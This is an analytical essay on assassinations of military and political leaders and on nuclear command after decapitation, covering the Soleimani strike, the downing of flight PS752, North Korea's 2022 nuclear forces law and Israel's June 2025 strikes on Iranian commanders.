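Less than a month after Panda's article appeared, North Korea adopted its law on "automatic" nuclear retaliation. According to the Quincy Institute, Pyongyang cited South Korea's conventional strike system among the dangers that justified the new doctrine. This is unusually direct evidence that plans to kill Kim affected how he prepared to retaliate, although a government that wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons would probably blame its enemies in any case.

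## The killing of Qassem Soleimani, January 2020

On 3 January 2020 the United States killed Major General Qassem Soleimani of Iran, a country with which it was not openly at war. Soleimani led the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, a drone attacked vehicles, including his, on the road out of Baghdad's international airport at about one in the morning. The strike also killed four other Iranian officers, Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis and four of al-Muhandis's men. Al-Muhandis was deputy commander of the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella group of militias that belongs to the Iraqi state.

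The attackers had to know when Soleimani would land, which vehicle he got into and which road it took. The Pentagon's statement did not explain how they knew, but the circumstances favoured them. ASIS International's *United States Launched Drone Strike to Kill Iranian General* recounts that he had just flown in and was leaving the airport by car, in a country where American forces already had bases. The strike is therefore poor evidence that anyone could find Kim Jong Un in wartime, though it is better evidence that an American president would order his killing if he were found.

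### Washington's reasons and what was new

The Pentagon called the killing defensive and said Soleimani was "actively developing plans" to attack American diplomats and troops (Los Angeles Times, *Iran's Gen. Qassem Suleimani killed in U.S. airstrike at Baghdad airport*, 2020). Officials spoke of an imminent threat. They also blamed him for earlier attacks, including one that killed an American contractor on 27 December, and said the strike should deter future attacks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Prepares for Retaliation After Strike Kills Iranian Quds Force Commander*).

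These reasons carry different legal weight, because a state has a much stronger claim to self-defence against an imminent attack than against one that is over. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said Washington had not shown that the strike was necessary, and that without an actual imminent threat to life it was unlawful. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, called her conclusions "spurious". In his reply, excerpted by The Iran Primer, he defended the strike as a response to "an escalating series of armed attacks" over the preceding months. That argument relies on what Soleimani had already done, and a foreign leader with a similar record might have found it more alarming than the claim that an attack was imminent.

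Callamard (2020), in *Use of armed drones for targeted killings*, identified the strike as the first time a state had used an armed drone against a senior official of another state on the territory of a third. Earlier drone killings had targeted members of armed groups. The United States had killed the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto by shooting down his plane in 1943, but that was in a declared war. States had also assassinated people in peacetime, usually without admitting it, whereas Washington announced Soleimani's killing within hours.

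Lawyers disagreed about whether the United States and Iran were in an undeclared war. Some hold that a single shot by one state at another starts an armed conflict. Callamard pointed out that, on this theory, they might have fought dozens of separate wars in six months, or one continuous war, or a war whose only battlefield was Soleimani's car. The Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of war, had concluded that a brief conflict began in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and had since ended. Other researchers argued that attacks in November and December had started a new conflict, which made Soleimani a lawful target. Neither government said it was at war, before or after the strike. Given this disagreement, a general in Soleimani's position could hardly have told from the law whether he was safe.

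### Iran's reply

Iran retaliated five days later, at about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January, by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American and allied troops, Ain al-Asad and a base in Irbil. These figures come from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), an inquiry into the airliner that Iran shot down later that morning. Iran said the attack took five minutes, while American sources said it lasted about two hours. The Iraqi prime minister's office said Iran had told him shortly beforehand that it would retaliate. The United States did not strike back after the attack, which, according to Gulf Times' *US killing of Iran's top general unlawful*, killed no American soldiers at Ain al-Asad but left dozens with brain trauma.

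The leaders who ordered Iran's retaliation were all alive and had time to think. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, approved it through Iran's Supreme National Security Council. He had lost a valued subordinate but could still direct his forces, so Soleimani's killing was a decapitation strike only in a loose sense. It is therefore weak evidence of how a state would retaliate after losing the person who gives the orders. Israel's killing of Iran's top commanders in June 2025 was a closer test.

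The episode shows what a living leader can contribute. In *The Islamic Republic Returns to Offense*, Alfoneh describes Khamenei as cautious and averse to risk. Khamenei could choose what to strike and on which day, and then stop. An order written before Soleimani's death could not have accounted for how Washington was behaving that week.

### How an air-defence crew shot down flight 752

Iran expected an American counterattack that night and put its air defences on their highest alert. About four hours after Iran launched its missiles, one crew mistook an airliner for an incoming weapon and fired at it. The case shows in unusual detail how people can launch in reply to an attack that has not happened, although it involved no nuclear weapons and no machine made the decision.

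The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. It reached its position west of Tehran around midnight. Iran's final accident report, which AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) quotes at length, blames the disaster on an error in identifying the threat. According to Iran, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54 and failed to realign it with north, which put its bearings out by 105 degrees. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran's main international airport at 06:12, after civilian and military controllers had both cleared it. Iran gives these times for what followed:

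- **06:13:56:** The operator detects the airliner and classes it as a threat.
- **06:14:19:** He tries to report it to his coordination centre, but the message does not get through.
- **06:14:39:** With no answer, he fires a missile.
- **06:15:09:** He fires a second one.
- **06:18:23:** The aircraft hits the ground. All 176 people on board die.

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, then said the operator had ten seconds to decide. But by Iran's own timings, the operator fired 43 seconds after he classed the aircraft as a threat and 20 seconds after the failed call. He fired again half a minute later.

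Canada's Transportation Safety Board called Iran's explanation plausible but said Iran had supplied no evidence for it and had not explained why the errors occurred (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called Iran's report a "cynical attempt to hide the true reasons" for the disaster, according to Iran International.

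The Canadian government's inquiry could draw on classified intelligence. It was hardly neutral, since 55 of the dead were Canadian citizens and Canada was seeking reparations, but it agreed with Iran on the central point, that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot the plane down.

The inquiry was more doubtful about the claimed misalignment. An error of 105 degrees would have made a plane leaving the airport, which lay to the south-east, appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. But moving the system such a short distance should not normally upset its alignment, and a false bearing would not have hidden that the aircraft was climbing. Iran also said that the crew had left the system on standby until 06:07, which the inquiry found hard to believe on a night of maximum alert. If the radar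 was on, the crew had probably already tracked four other departing airliners in the wrong place, and their superiors should have noticed.

Nobody outside Iran has confirmed that the operator called the coordination centre. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or a clogged network had stopped the operator from getting through. Neither the Canadian inquiry nor Tehran's military prosecutor found evidence of jamming. The Government of Canada thought it more likely that the alert had generated more traffic than the network, or the officers at the other end, could handle.

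This is a serious problem for any system that, like the Soviet Perimeter, treats silence as a sign of attack. If the line near Tehran failed, it was probably because too many people were using it. That is most likely to happen during an alert, which is also when such a system would be switched on. But Perimeter has sensors for nuclear explosions, which are a much better safeguard than anything the Tor-M1 operator had.

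The evidence suggests that the operator who fired did not have delegated authority to do so. Iran's interim report of July 2020, quoted by the aviation group OPSGROUP, says in effect that an operator who cannot reach the centre and has received no order to fire "is not authorised" to do so. The Canadian inquiry thought Iran had probably passed authority to fire to a lower level than usual, though very probably not as low as the operator. It found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without permission.

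The operator was supposed to hold fire if the link broke, but he fired anyway, and nothing physically prevented him. This was a small-scale version of the always/never problem, because a lock that needed a code from the centre would have saved the airliner but would also have left the crew unable to fire at a real cruise missile while the link was down.

Unlike the crew, a machine would have followed its firing rule, so the outcome would have depended on what that rule was. A machine designed to hold fire without an order would have spared flight 752, but one designed to fire when the link failed would have shot it down on the same false bearing. Iran said its military had the flight plan and was receiving civilian radar data, which could have prevented the mistake, but the Canadian inquiry could not establish whether any of this information reached the crew.

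The comparison with nuclear retaliation has limits. An air-defence crew has to fire before a missile arrives, and often expects to be the enemy's first target. Officers retaliating for a dead leader could wait for better information if they expected their weapons to survive, as British submarine crews do.

### The reaction in North Korea

North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, said nothing about the killing for three days. Its first report, on 6 January, noted that China and Russia had condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter, but added no criticism of its own. A lesser propaganda outlet had gone further the day before, saying the Middle East could become a "graveyard" for the United States, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says Middle East could become 'graveyard' for US* (2020).

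KCNA also left out Soleimani's name, according to an Associated Press story in Courthouse News, *Baghdad Drone Strike Echoes as Far as North Korea*. Rachel Minyoung Lee, an analyst at the news service NK Pro, told the NZ Herald that the omission showed how sensitive the subject was. Other experts thought the government did not want to remind its people that powerful men can be killed. Yet Radio Free Asia's *Official (and Unofficial) News of Soleimani Killing Spreads in North Korea's Capital* found people in Pyongyang surprised that state media had acknowledged the killing so quickly. The three days of silence may therefore be weaker evidence of Kim's state of mind than they seemed in Seoul or Washington.

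The evidence that Pyongyang was paying attention is firmer. The South Korean scholar Hwang Ildo counted more than 30 articles on tensions between the United States and Iran in the party newspaper, *Rodong Sinmun*, from August 2019 onwards. But Kim's announcement that he no longer felt bound by his pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests was not a response to the strike, because state media had published it two days earlier, on New Year's Day.

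Accounts of what Kim concluded from the strike are conjecture. The Japan Times (2020) suggested that it had revived his worst fears and convinced him that giving up his arsenal would be suicidal. Koh Yu-hwan, an adviser to South Korea's president, expected the North to say that it had no choice but to strengthen its nuclear deterrent. Du Hyeogn Cha, a former South Korean presidential aide, thought Kim would hesitate to resume major tests because he could no longer assume that Trump would avoid using force. These predictions are compatible, since a frightened leader might build more weapons while avoiding major tests. Neither Koh nor Cha predicted a change in who could launch the weapons.

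One account links the strike to North Korea's command arrangements. Daily NK's *Kim Jong Un urges wartime readiness after Soleimani killing*, citing anonymous military sources, says Kim ordered a special training programme on 4 January, the day after the strike. The programme assumed that an enemy had wiped out the military leadership. The headquarters of the army, navy and air force would then take direct control of lower units, and field commanders would practise fighting without orders from above. Officers reportedly also saw the programme as a test of their loyalty.

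Nobody has confirmed this account, and the article misdates several events to December. If the account is right, Kim responded to the strike almost immediately by training people to carry on without their superiors. But the article does not mention nuclear weapons, and practising leading troops without orders does not give an officer authority to launch a nuclear missile.

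## North Korea's 2022 law on "automatic" nuclear retaliation

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed a law that requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the system for commanding the nuclear forces. "Automatically" could mean by a machine like Perimeter, or by officers carrying out a plan that Kim Jong Un has already approved.

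The previous law, of April 2013, had no such provision. Its fourth article, as set out in *DPRK's NC3 System* (Cheon 2019), allowed North Korea to use nuclear weapons only on the final order of the armed forces' supreme commander, Kim, and only in response to an attack by a hostile nuclear state. Cheon, a South Korean army officer, found no document explaining who could give the order if Kim could not. Read literally, the 2013 law allowed nobody to launch nuclear weapons after Kim's death.

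### The three clauses on command

The first of three clauses in Article 3 of the 2022 law places the nuclear forces under Kim's "monolithic command" and gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status* carries this official English wording. The clause identifies Kim by his state office, president of the State Affairs, whereas the 2013 law used his military title.

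Analysts disagree about whether the new title matters. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argues in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, published by the Asia Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), that it moved the decision from the military to the state as a whole, so that political effects would count alongside military ones. Smith and Bernstein, writing for 38 North, took it as a possible sign that Kim does not want his generals to have a larger role in nuclear command. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, replies in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that command still belongs to Kim alone.

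The law's second clause sets up a "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members Kim appoints to assist him "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". The law does not list the members. Lee Sangkyu expects them to come from the State Affairs Commission, the ruling party and the armed forces. He also thinks the organisation will have a planning department that prepares strikes and sends unlock codes to launch units. Jun expects the organisation's role to be "very nominal". Both could be right, since a body with no real say in Kim's decision might still handle the codes and the plans. If so, it would be best placed to launch after his death.

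Under the third clause, if an attack by hostile forces has "placed in danger" the command and control system, a nuclear strike follows "according to the operation plan decided in advance". According to Lee Sangkyu, the targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command centre. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) identified this provision as new.

The clause does not mention Kim's death. Killing him would presumably meet the condition, but so might cutting the cables between him and his missiles. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda read the clause as a message that hacking or bombing Kim's links to his forces would not spare the United States and South Korea from nuclear retaliation.

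The condition is also loose, because a command system can be in danger while Kim is alive, in touch with his forces and hoping to end the war. In that case, the first clause leaves the decision to him, but the third calls for an immediate strike, and Article 3 does not specify which clause prevails. Officers who could still reach Kim would almost certainly wait for his order, so the third clause probably matters only when they cannot reach him.

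### Attacks on the leadership as grounds for nuclear use

Elsewhere, the law lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons, and CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarises them. Only one mentions the leadership. It applies when a nuclear or conventional attack on the leadership or the nuclear command organisation has happened or is imminent.

Two of the other conditions could also cover a strike on the leadership. One is an actual or imminent lethal attack on important strategic targets, which Smith and Bernstein think clearly includes strikes on Kim and his command system. The other is a "catastrophic crisis" that threatens the state's existence or its people's safety. Jun thinks this is broad enough to include an internal political or economic crisis, even without a foreign attack. The last two conditions are an actual or imminent attack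 with weapons of mass destruction, and a need to seize the initiative in a war or stop it from spreading.

These conditions govern when Kim may choose to use nuclear weapons, including before an enemy has struck. The third clause of Article 3 covers a strike that follows even if he cannot choose. That clause refers to danger resulting from an attack, while the word "imminent" belongs to the list of conditions. Under the law's terms, a suspected attack would therefore allow Kim to fire first but would not trigger the automatic strike. This matters because an automatic launch on suspicion alone would be much more likely to follow a false alarm. Early news reports missed the distinction. DefenceTalk and Radio Free Asia's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un vows to never give up nuclear weapons* both described an automatic strike in response to an attack that was only imminent.

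The 2013 law was narrower, treating nuclear weapons as a way to deter, repel and retaliate against an invasion or attack by a nuclear-armed state. The 2022 law allows first use in a conventional war. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean foreign policy institute IFANS, describes this change as a move away from nuclear weapons as a last resort. Both laws promise not to threaten non-nuclear states unless they join a nuclear state in attacking North Korea. This promise offers South Korea little reassurance because it would fight alongside the United States.

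### A machine, an order or an official?

Lee Sangkyu takes the third clause to refer to an "automated nuclear strike system", probably similar to Perimeter, which North Korea would try to build over the long term. He thinks it goes too far to infer that Kim has delegated launch authority to anyone. The word "automatically" and the lack of any reference to a person who would order the strike support his reading. But the official English version of the clause mentions a strike and a plan, not a system, and a plan "decided in advance" could be a set of sealed written orders.

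His comparison also assumes that Perimeter launches its command missile without human involvement. According to the better evidence, three officers in a bunker had to act, so a faithful North Korean copy would also involve people. If the system is a long-term project, North Korea in 2022 either had another way to carry out the clause or could not carry it out.

Smith and Bernstein think the third clause describes a pre-set order. They accept that the wording sounds like the Dead Hand but find evidence of "humans in the loop" in the second clause, because the command organisation takes part from decision to execution. This evidence is weaker than the wording of the third clause itself. The organisation's job is to assist Kim, who by then might be dead or out of reach, and they admit that it is unclear how its role fits with a plan fixed beforehand. In the third clause, "decided in advance"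 is close to a definition of a pre-set order, and "automatically" could mean only that nobody may reconsider it.

Panda suggested that the law might allow a designated official to authorise a launch if Kim were killed. In a Reuters analysis, which The Business Standard reprinted as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, he called a technical system like the Soviet one unlikely for the time being and expected North Korea to rely on "organizational steps". For example, the First Secretary of the ruling party could release the weapons by confirming that Kim had died in the war.

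Article 3 does not provide for such an official, and Smith and Bernstein found nothing in the law that suggested an intention to pass authority to a successor. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), an analysis of the country's 2026 constitution, nonetheless treats devolved launch authority as already part of the 2022 law. The wording supports Smith and Bernstein, but Panda's example does not need a full successor. The First Secretary would only have to establish a fact, and somebody has to do that before officers can act on the third clause.

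Salma Shaheen, who teaches defence studies at King's College London, offers another interpretation in APLN's *North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine*. She thinks "automatically" and "immediately" imply pre-delegation, with someone other than Kim launching the strike. But she notes that Kim has shown little or no inclination to share this power. She also finds the wording hard to reconcile with pre-delegation, because an immediate strike under a fixed plan leaves officers very little to judge.

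The reading that best fits the text combines Smith and Bernstein's with Panda's. Kim sets the order in advance, an official or small group confirms that the condition has been met, and crews carry it out. This would not be automated retaliation, since people would act at each stage. It would also give the official more power than the law suggests, because someone who only has to certify that Kim is dead could prevent a nuclear war by refusing, or start one by certifying it too soon. Kim would need to trust that person almost as much as he would trust an heir. Cheon cites a 2017 study in which Lee Yun-gul considered Kim's sisters, Kim Yo Jong and Kim Sol Song, the most likely successors because Kim trusts only his family.

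All these readings interpret a law that Kim can ignore. Davenport expected that a law passed by a largely symbolic parliament would not stop North Korea from changing its policy. The text is good evidence of what Kim wanted his enemies to believe in September 2022, but much weaker evidence of what orders his officers held. Unlike the Cold War superpowers, North Korea has published the threat while keeping the arrangements for carrying it out secret, so it can benefit from the fear of an automated retaliation system without building one.

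### What the clause would need to work

Officers could not act on the third clause unless they knew that the command system was in danger. Perimeter's designers installed sensors for nuclear explosions for this purpose. Such sensors would be much less useful to North Korea because the South's weapons are conventional, and a Hyunmoo-5 that hit Kim's bunker would not produce the radiation or intense flash of a nuclear blast. A North Korean version of Perimeter would therefore lose its best safeguard and rely mostly on lost contact, which can have innocent causes. Lee Sangkyu believes the clause is meant to deter KMPR, but Perimeter's design is badly suited to detecting that kind of attack.

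North Korea also has little ability to see an attack coming. Lee Sangkyu describes its early warning system as weak, and Shaheen doubts that it could reliably detect and assess a small cruise missile attack. The system has begun to improve. Satellite images from March 2025 showed the country's first airborne early warning aircraft, an Ilyushin Il-76 with a large radar dome on its back, close to completion at Pyongyang's international airport (38 North, *Quick Take*, 2025). North Korea displayed the aircraft that November at a ceremony for the air force's 80th anniversary (Majumdar and Udoshi, *North Korea's air force displays new capabilities*).

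One aircraft cannot monitor South Korea around the clock. Jung Chang Wook, who heads a defence think tank in Seoul, estimated that the North would need at least four (Euronews, 2025). Stars and Stripes (2025) described the country's aerial surveillance as far behind that of its rivals. More aircraft would give Kim a better chance of reaching shelter or ordering a launch himself. But radar can only track what is approaching, so it cannot establish whether Kim survived or detect a special forces team already on the ground.

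Automatic retaliation also requires a communications link that survives the attack. Cheon's 2019 account of North Korean military communications relies partly on defectors and may be out of date. The army mostly used telephones, with radio and couriers as alternatives. Ordinary cable was more common than fibre-optic cable, though underground fibre connected the General Staff with front-line units. Cheon thought similar lines probably ran from Kim's headquarters to the missile and warhead bases, and from those bases to the sites where mobile launchers would disperse. Buried fibre is hard to jam or tap, but a bomb can cut it, and a courier may be too slow for a strike that has to be immediate.

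Computers played a limited part. The General Staff and the corps headquarters had a computer-based command system, but lower units apparently did not, and defectors said they had never trained with one. In 2014, after reorganising its missile units as the Strategic Forces Command, North Korea announced that it had "automated" their launch systems. The stated purpose was to carry out Kim's orders promptly. Automation of this kind helps carry out a living leader's orders faster but does not replace him, so the word "automated" does not necessarily mean that missiles can launch without his order.

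Kim may be unable to contact ships and submarines. Cheon suggested that Kim could give their crews a target and a time of attack before they sailed. Such a fully pre-set order would be very hard to cancel. If the crisis ended while a submarine was out of contact, its crew might carry out the attack anyway.

The warheads must also be mounted on the missiles. Lee Yun-gul suggested, in a study Cheon found reasonable, that a body under the party's Central Military Commission keeps the warheads in peacetime. If Kim decided to use them, a special unit would collect them, drive them to the missile bases and mount them. Kim would then give a separate order to launch. Cheon warned that accidents, ambushes or theft could interrupt the journey. In 2017, War on the Rocks raised the possibility that North Korea did not keep even its land-based weapons assembled in peacetime.

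These precautions protect Kim against a rebellious general, but if an enemy killed him without warning, they would prevent the automatic retaliation that the third clause requires. The missiles would be ready only if he had already moved the warheads out of storage, as he would in a crisis. The 2022 law seems intended to reduce this problem. Jun notes that it requires the weapons to be ready for launch on order "in any conditions and circumstances", a higher level of alert than most small and medium nuclear powers maintain. He worries that North Korea's safety and security systems are not good enough to make this safe.

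Finally, the crews would have to obey an order to start or widen a nuclear war on behalf of a leader who was probably dead. The order might come from officers they had never met, and they could expect American retaliation within hours. After Kim's purges, few would lightly disobey him while he was alive, but fear of him is a much weaker motive after his death. Replacing the crews with a machine would remove this doubt, which is the strongest practical argument for Lee Sangkyu's prediction, but it would not move the warheads, repair the cables or make lost contact easier to interpret.

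### The "nuclear trigger" drills

North Korea calls one of its command systems the "nuclear trigger", a name that makes it sound much more like a doomsday machine than it is. According to *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* (Davenport, 2024), the system allows rocket launchers to switch from conventional to nuclear ammunition. North Korea said it first tested the system on 22 April 2024, in a drill where rocket launchers fired several short-range ballistic missiles towards the sea east of the peninsula.

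KCNA reported that the missiles hit their targets accurately and that Kim was greatly satisfied. It claimed that the system substantially strengthened the country's "prompt counterattack capacity" and that the drill was a chance to re-examine how reliably the whole nuclear force could be commanded and managed. Observers outside North Korea have confirmed only the launches.

Kim oversaw a second drill on 8 May 2025, which used short-range ballistic missiles and long-range artillery to simulate a nuclear counterstrike on American and South Korean forces. *North Korea Conducts Nuclear Strike Drill* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the drill was meant to verify the command and mobilisation of the nuclear missiles. North Korea partly justified it by citing an exercise in Alaska two weeks earlier, in which American troops had practised shooting down an intercontinental missile. KCNA said that American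 and South Korean exercises required the North to maintain "a rapid reaction capability".

Neither drill is evidence of automated retaliation. KCNA's accounts describe forces in both drills practising how to respond to orders from a leadership that was alive and in contact, with Kim himself present in 2025. To test the third clause of Article 3, North Korea would have to start by cutting off the top command, then see whether anyone detected the loss and whether the launch units acted on the advance plan. KCNA described no such test. The closest reported rehearsal is the training programme that Daily NK described after Soleimani's death.

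The drills are more relevant to readiness. If launch units can switch quickly to nuclear ammunition, less time passes between an order and a strike, whoever gives the order. But the switch is fast only if warheads are kept near the launchers, which weakens the physical control Kim gets from storing them separately. The drills also involve the short-range weapons that Panda expected him to delegate first.

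### Was the law a response to South Korea or to killings abroad?

Most analysts who discussed the law's motive in 2022 thought it was a response to South Korea and the United States. Lee Sangkyu connected the third clause with KMPR, while Smith and Bernstein saw a reference to Kill Chain in the law's conditions for nuclear use. Davenport pointed to joint exercises in which the allies had simulated killing the North's leaders. An article in the Business Standard cited the journalist Bob Woodward's account that the Trump administration privately reviewed and updated plans for a decapitation strike in 2017. None of these sources mentioned the killing of Soleimani.

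Kim gave his own reasons in a speech on the day the law passed. *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive strikes* (Smith, 2022) reports that he cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse. The official English text, *Policy Speech at the Seventh Session of the 14th Supreme People's Assembly* (Kim, 2022), refers in that passage to the whole "three-axis system". The passage is direct evidence that Kim had South Korea's plans in mind, but it is weaker evidence about Article 3, because he was arguing there for more and better weapons, not explaining why retaliation should be automatic.

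He came closest to citing foreign events when he spoke of countries that had met "a tragic end" after making "wrong choices" under American pressure. He did not name them, though Iraq and Libya are the obvious candidates. He was explaining his refusal to give up nuclear weapons, so the lesson he drew was to keep the arsenal, not to change who could launch it. Soleimani's killing does not fit the passage well, because Iran's government survived it and Iran had no nuclear weapons to surrender.

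The timing also points towards South Korea. The law came 32 months after Soleimani's death but only four months after Yoon took office and put new emphasis on Kill Chain. KMPR had been public for six years, so its existence alone does not explain why Kim acted in 2022.

Some of the explanation is unrelated to fear of assassination. Panda saw the law as part of a process, under way since at least 2019, in which North Korea's doctrine caught up with its growing arsenal. The IFANS paper similarly argues that the law brought together policies North Korea had already revealed through statements and weapons tests after a party congress in January 2021. North Korea would probably have updated the 2013 law at about this time whoever governed South Korea.

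The third clause makes most sense as a reply to plans, such as South Korea's, to kill Kim or cut him off from his forces. A growing arsenal does not explain it, because Kim could have expanded his forces and claimed the right to strike first without changing the rules on command. Soleimani's death may have made the danger more vivid, but there is no direct evidence that it shaped the law.

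## Israel's killing of Iran's commanders, June 2025

In 2024 Israel killed two enemy leaders who had reason to think they were well protected. Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of the Palestinian group Hamas, died on 31 July in a government guesthouse in Tehran. He had come to Tehran for the inauguration of Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian. On 27 September Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, in his bunker in Beirut. Several of his commanders and an Iranian general died with him.

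Soleimani had been in a car on a public road. Haniyeh was the guest of a state with a large security service and Nasrallah was underground, so Israel probably had informants close to them or access to their communications. It had certainly penetrated Hezbollah's supply chain. Ten days before Nasrallah's death, it began detonating explosives hidden in pagers and radios that thousands of the group's members carried. Iran's commanders knew all this, yet several slept at home on the night Israel attacked, as Doran points out in *Ultimate Deception* (2025). A speaker quoted in Israel Hayom's *The untold story of the Iran war* (2025) said that Israel did in one hour against Iran what had taken it ten days against Hezbollah.

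### The first hours of 13 June

Israel attacked at about 03:30 Tehran time on 13 June 2025. About 200 fighter aircraft used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets in the next three and a half hours, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*. The strikes killed Iran's three most senior officers: Mohammad Bagheri, chief of the General Staff; Hossein Salami, commander of the Revolutionary Guards; and Gholam Ali Rashid, whose headquarters directed all of Iran's forces in wartime. They also killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Guards' aerospace force, which operates Iran's long-range missiles, and the officers in charge of his missiles, drones and air defences. Hajizadeh had held the same post in 2020, when he explained the downing of flight 752 to the public. Israel deliberately did not target Iran's political leaders that night.

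Israeli planners wanted to hit 20 to 25 people at once, because they assumed that any survivors would be much harder to find. This comes from The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, which interviewed nine Israeli officials, five Iranian officials and two members of the Guards. The commanders were careful with phones, but their drivers and bodyguards carried them, and some guards even posted on social media. Khamenei had ordered larger bodyguard details because he feared assassinations, so the extra protection made his commanders easier to trace. (By the next war, Israel also had a new AI platform for finding leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026).)

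Accounts differ on why Hajizadeh and his staff were all in one place. Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that a fake message had summoned Iran's military leaders to a bunker, where an air strike killed 20 of them. An Israeli commentator described a fake phone call (The JC's *Israeli secret services used fake phone call to lure Iran's air force*, 2025). Iranian officials told The New York Times that Hajizadeh's staff had ignored a directive against gathering and held an emergency meeting at a base in Tehran (The Straits Times' *Miscalculation, precautions ignored by Iran led to Israeli strikes' extensive toll*, 2025). According to a missile analyst's blog, Iran's own plan for a surprise attack was to assemble the staff in that bunker (Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War, Part II*, 2025).

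These accounts could all be partly true, since people who expect to be summoned are more likely to believe a forged summons. But Israeli officials have an interest in making Iranians distrust their own communications, and the officials' stories conflict. In ProPublica's version, the message went out after the air attack had begun, while in The JC's, the deception started days earlier.

Israel attacked Iran's means of retaliation at the same time. About 70 commandos recruited by Mossad in Iran and neighbouring countries fired drones and missiles at air-defence batteries and missile launchers. According to *Iran Update Special Edition* (Parry, Carl and Ganzeveld, 2025), a bulletin co-published by the Institute for the Study of War, Israel had also reportedly built a secret drone base inside Iran and used it to attack launchers near Tehran. Aircraft bombed the tunnel entrances of underground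 missile bases near the Iraqi border. Many of the missiles inside were probably undamaged, but their crews could not get them out.

### How long Iran took to retaliate

The Institute for the Study of War reported that Iran first responded about six hours after the attack. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the response took less than 12 hours, and the Tehran Times reported 17 hours. The figures are compatible because they refer to different weapons.

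Iran first retaliated with more than 100 drones, none of which entered Israeli airspace, according to Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues (2025) in *Iran Update*. Their estimate that the drones were launched six hours after Israel's first strikes may be too late. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Twelve Days of Inferno* puts the launch at about 06:00 Tehran time, less than three hours after the first explosions.

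The 17-hour figure fits the first ballistic missiles. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle puts the first two waves at 16 and 17 hours after the attack, while Rezaei and colleagues say about 18. Al Jazeera's time of 21:30 in Tehran is also about 18 hours after. The sources may differ partly because they start counting at different times, since a spokesman for the Guards dated the attack to 04:00 (Message of Wisdom, 2025).

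Araghchi's figure is true only if the drones count as retaliation. He gave it on 1 March 2026, the day after Khamenei's death, while arguing that the loss of commanders had not weakened Iran, so he had an obvious reason to count from the drone launch (Business Today's *31 autonomous war units*, 2026). But Iran had learned in April 2024 that Israel and its allies could easily shoot down slow drones, and Parry and colleagues doubt that it would have chosen to rely on them. The 16 to 18 hours before Iran fired its first missiles is therefore the better measure of how far Israel disrupted its retaliation.

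Even that was quick for Iran. It had waited five days to retaliate after Soleimani's death, and 12 days after Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus in April 2024. Khamenei waited two months after Haniyeh's death before firing nearly 200 missiles at Israel. He had his full high command each time, so a slow response alone does not show that a strike has broken the chain of command.

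Iran's response in June 2025 was slow compared with its plans. Two days before the attack, Iran had said it was ready for an "immediate counterstrike" with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Two members of the Guards later told The New York Times that the plan was to fire up to 1,000. Iran fired about 100 in its first waves and about 200 by the following morning.

### Were the missing commanders or the missing launchers to blame?

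The Israeli commentator quoted by The JC said that nobody was left to order the 1,000-missile salvo. This is an exaggeration, because Khamenei was alive and somebody had ordered the drone attack. The two Guards members said Iran did not fire the salvo because damage to missile bases had made it impossible to move missiles quickly from storage to launchpads.

Part of the delay was deliberate. Two officials told The New York Times that when the Supreme National Security Council met that morning, Khamenei called for revenge but didn't want it rushed. Others at the meeting disagreed about when to respond and whether Iran could sustain a long war. Israeli analysts cited by ProPublica think Iran also held back because a commando attack on one launcher made it fear attacks on the others.

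The Iranian analyst Saeed Leilaz gave a more dramatic explanation, alleging that 120 to 150 launchers had exploded when crews activated them (Iran International's *Israel sabotaged missiles and hacked air defenses, Iranian analyst says*, 2025). That would be more launchers than the 100 Israel thought Iran had left at the end of the war, and no other source supports the claim.

Damage to the bases can't easily explain the whole delay. *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* (Binnie, 2025), published by the defence publisher Janes, notes that Israel did not attack every known missile base within range at the outset. Some crews could probably have fired that morning if ordered to, but no missiles came until the evening.

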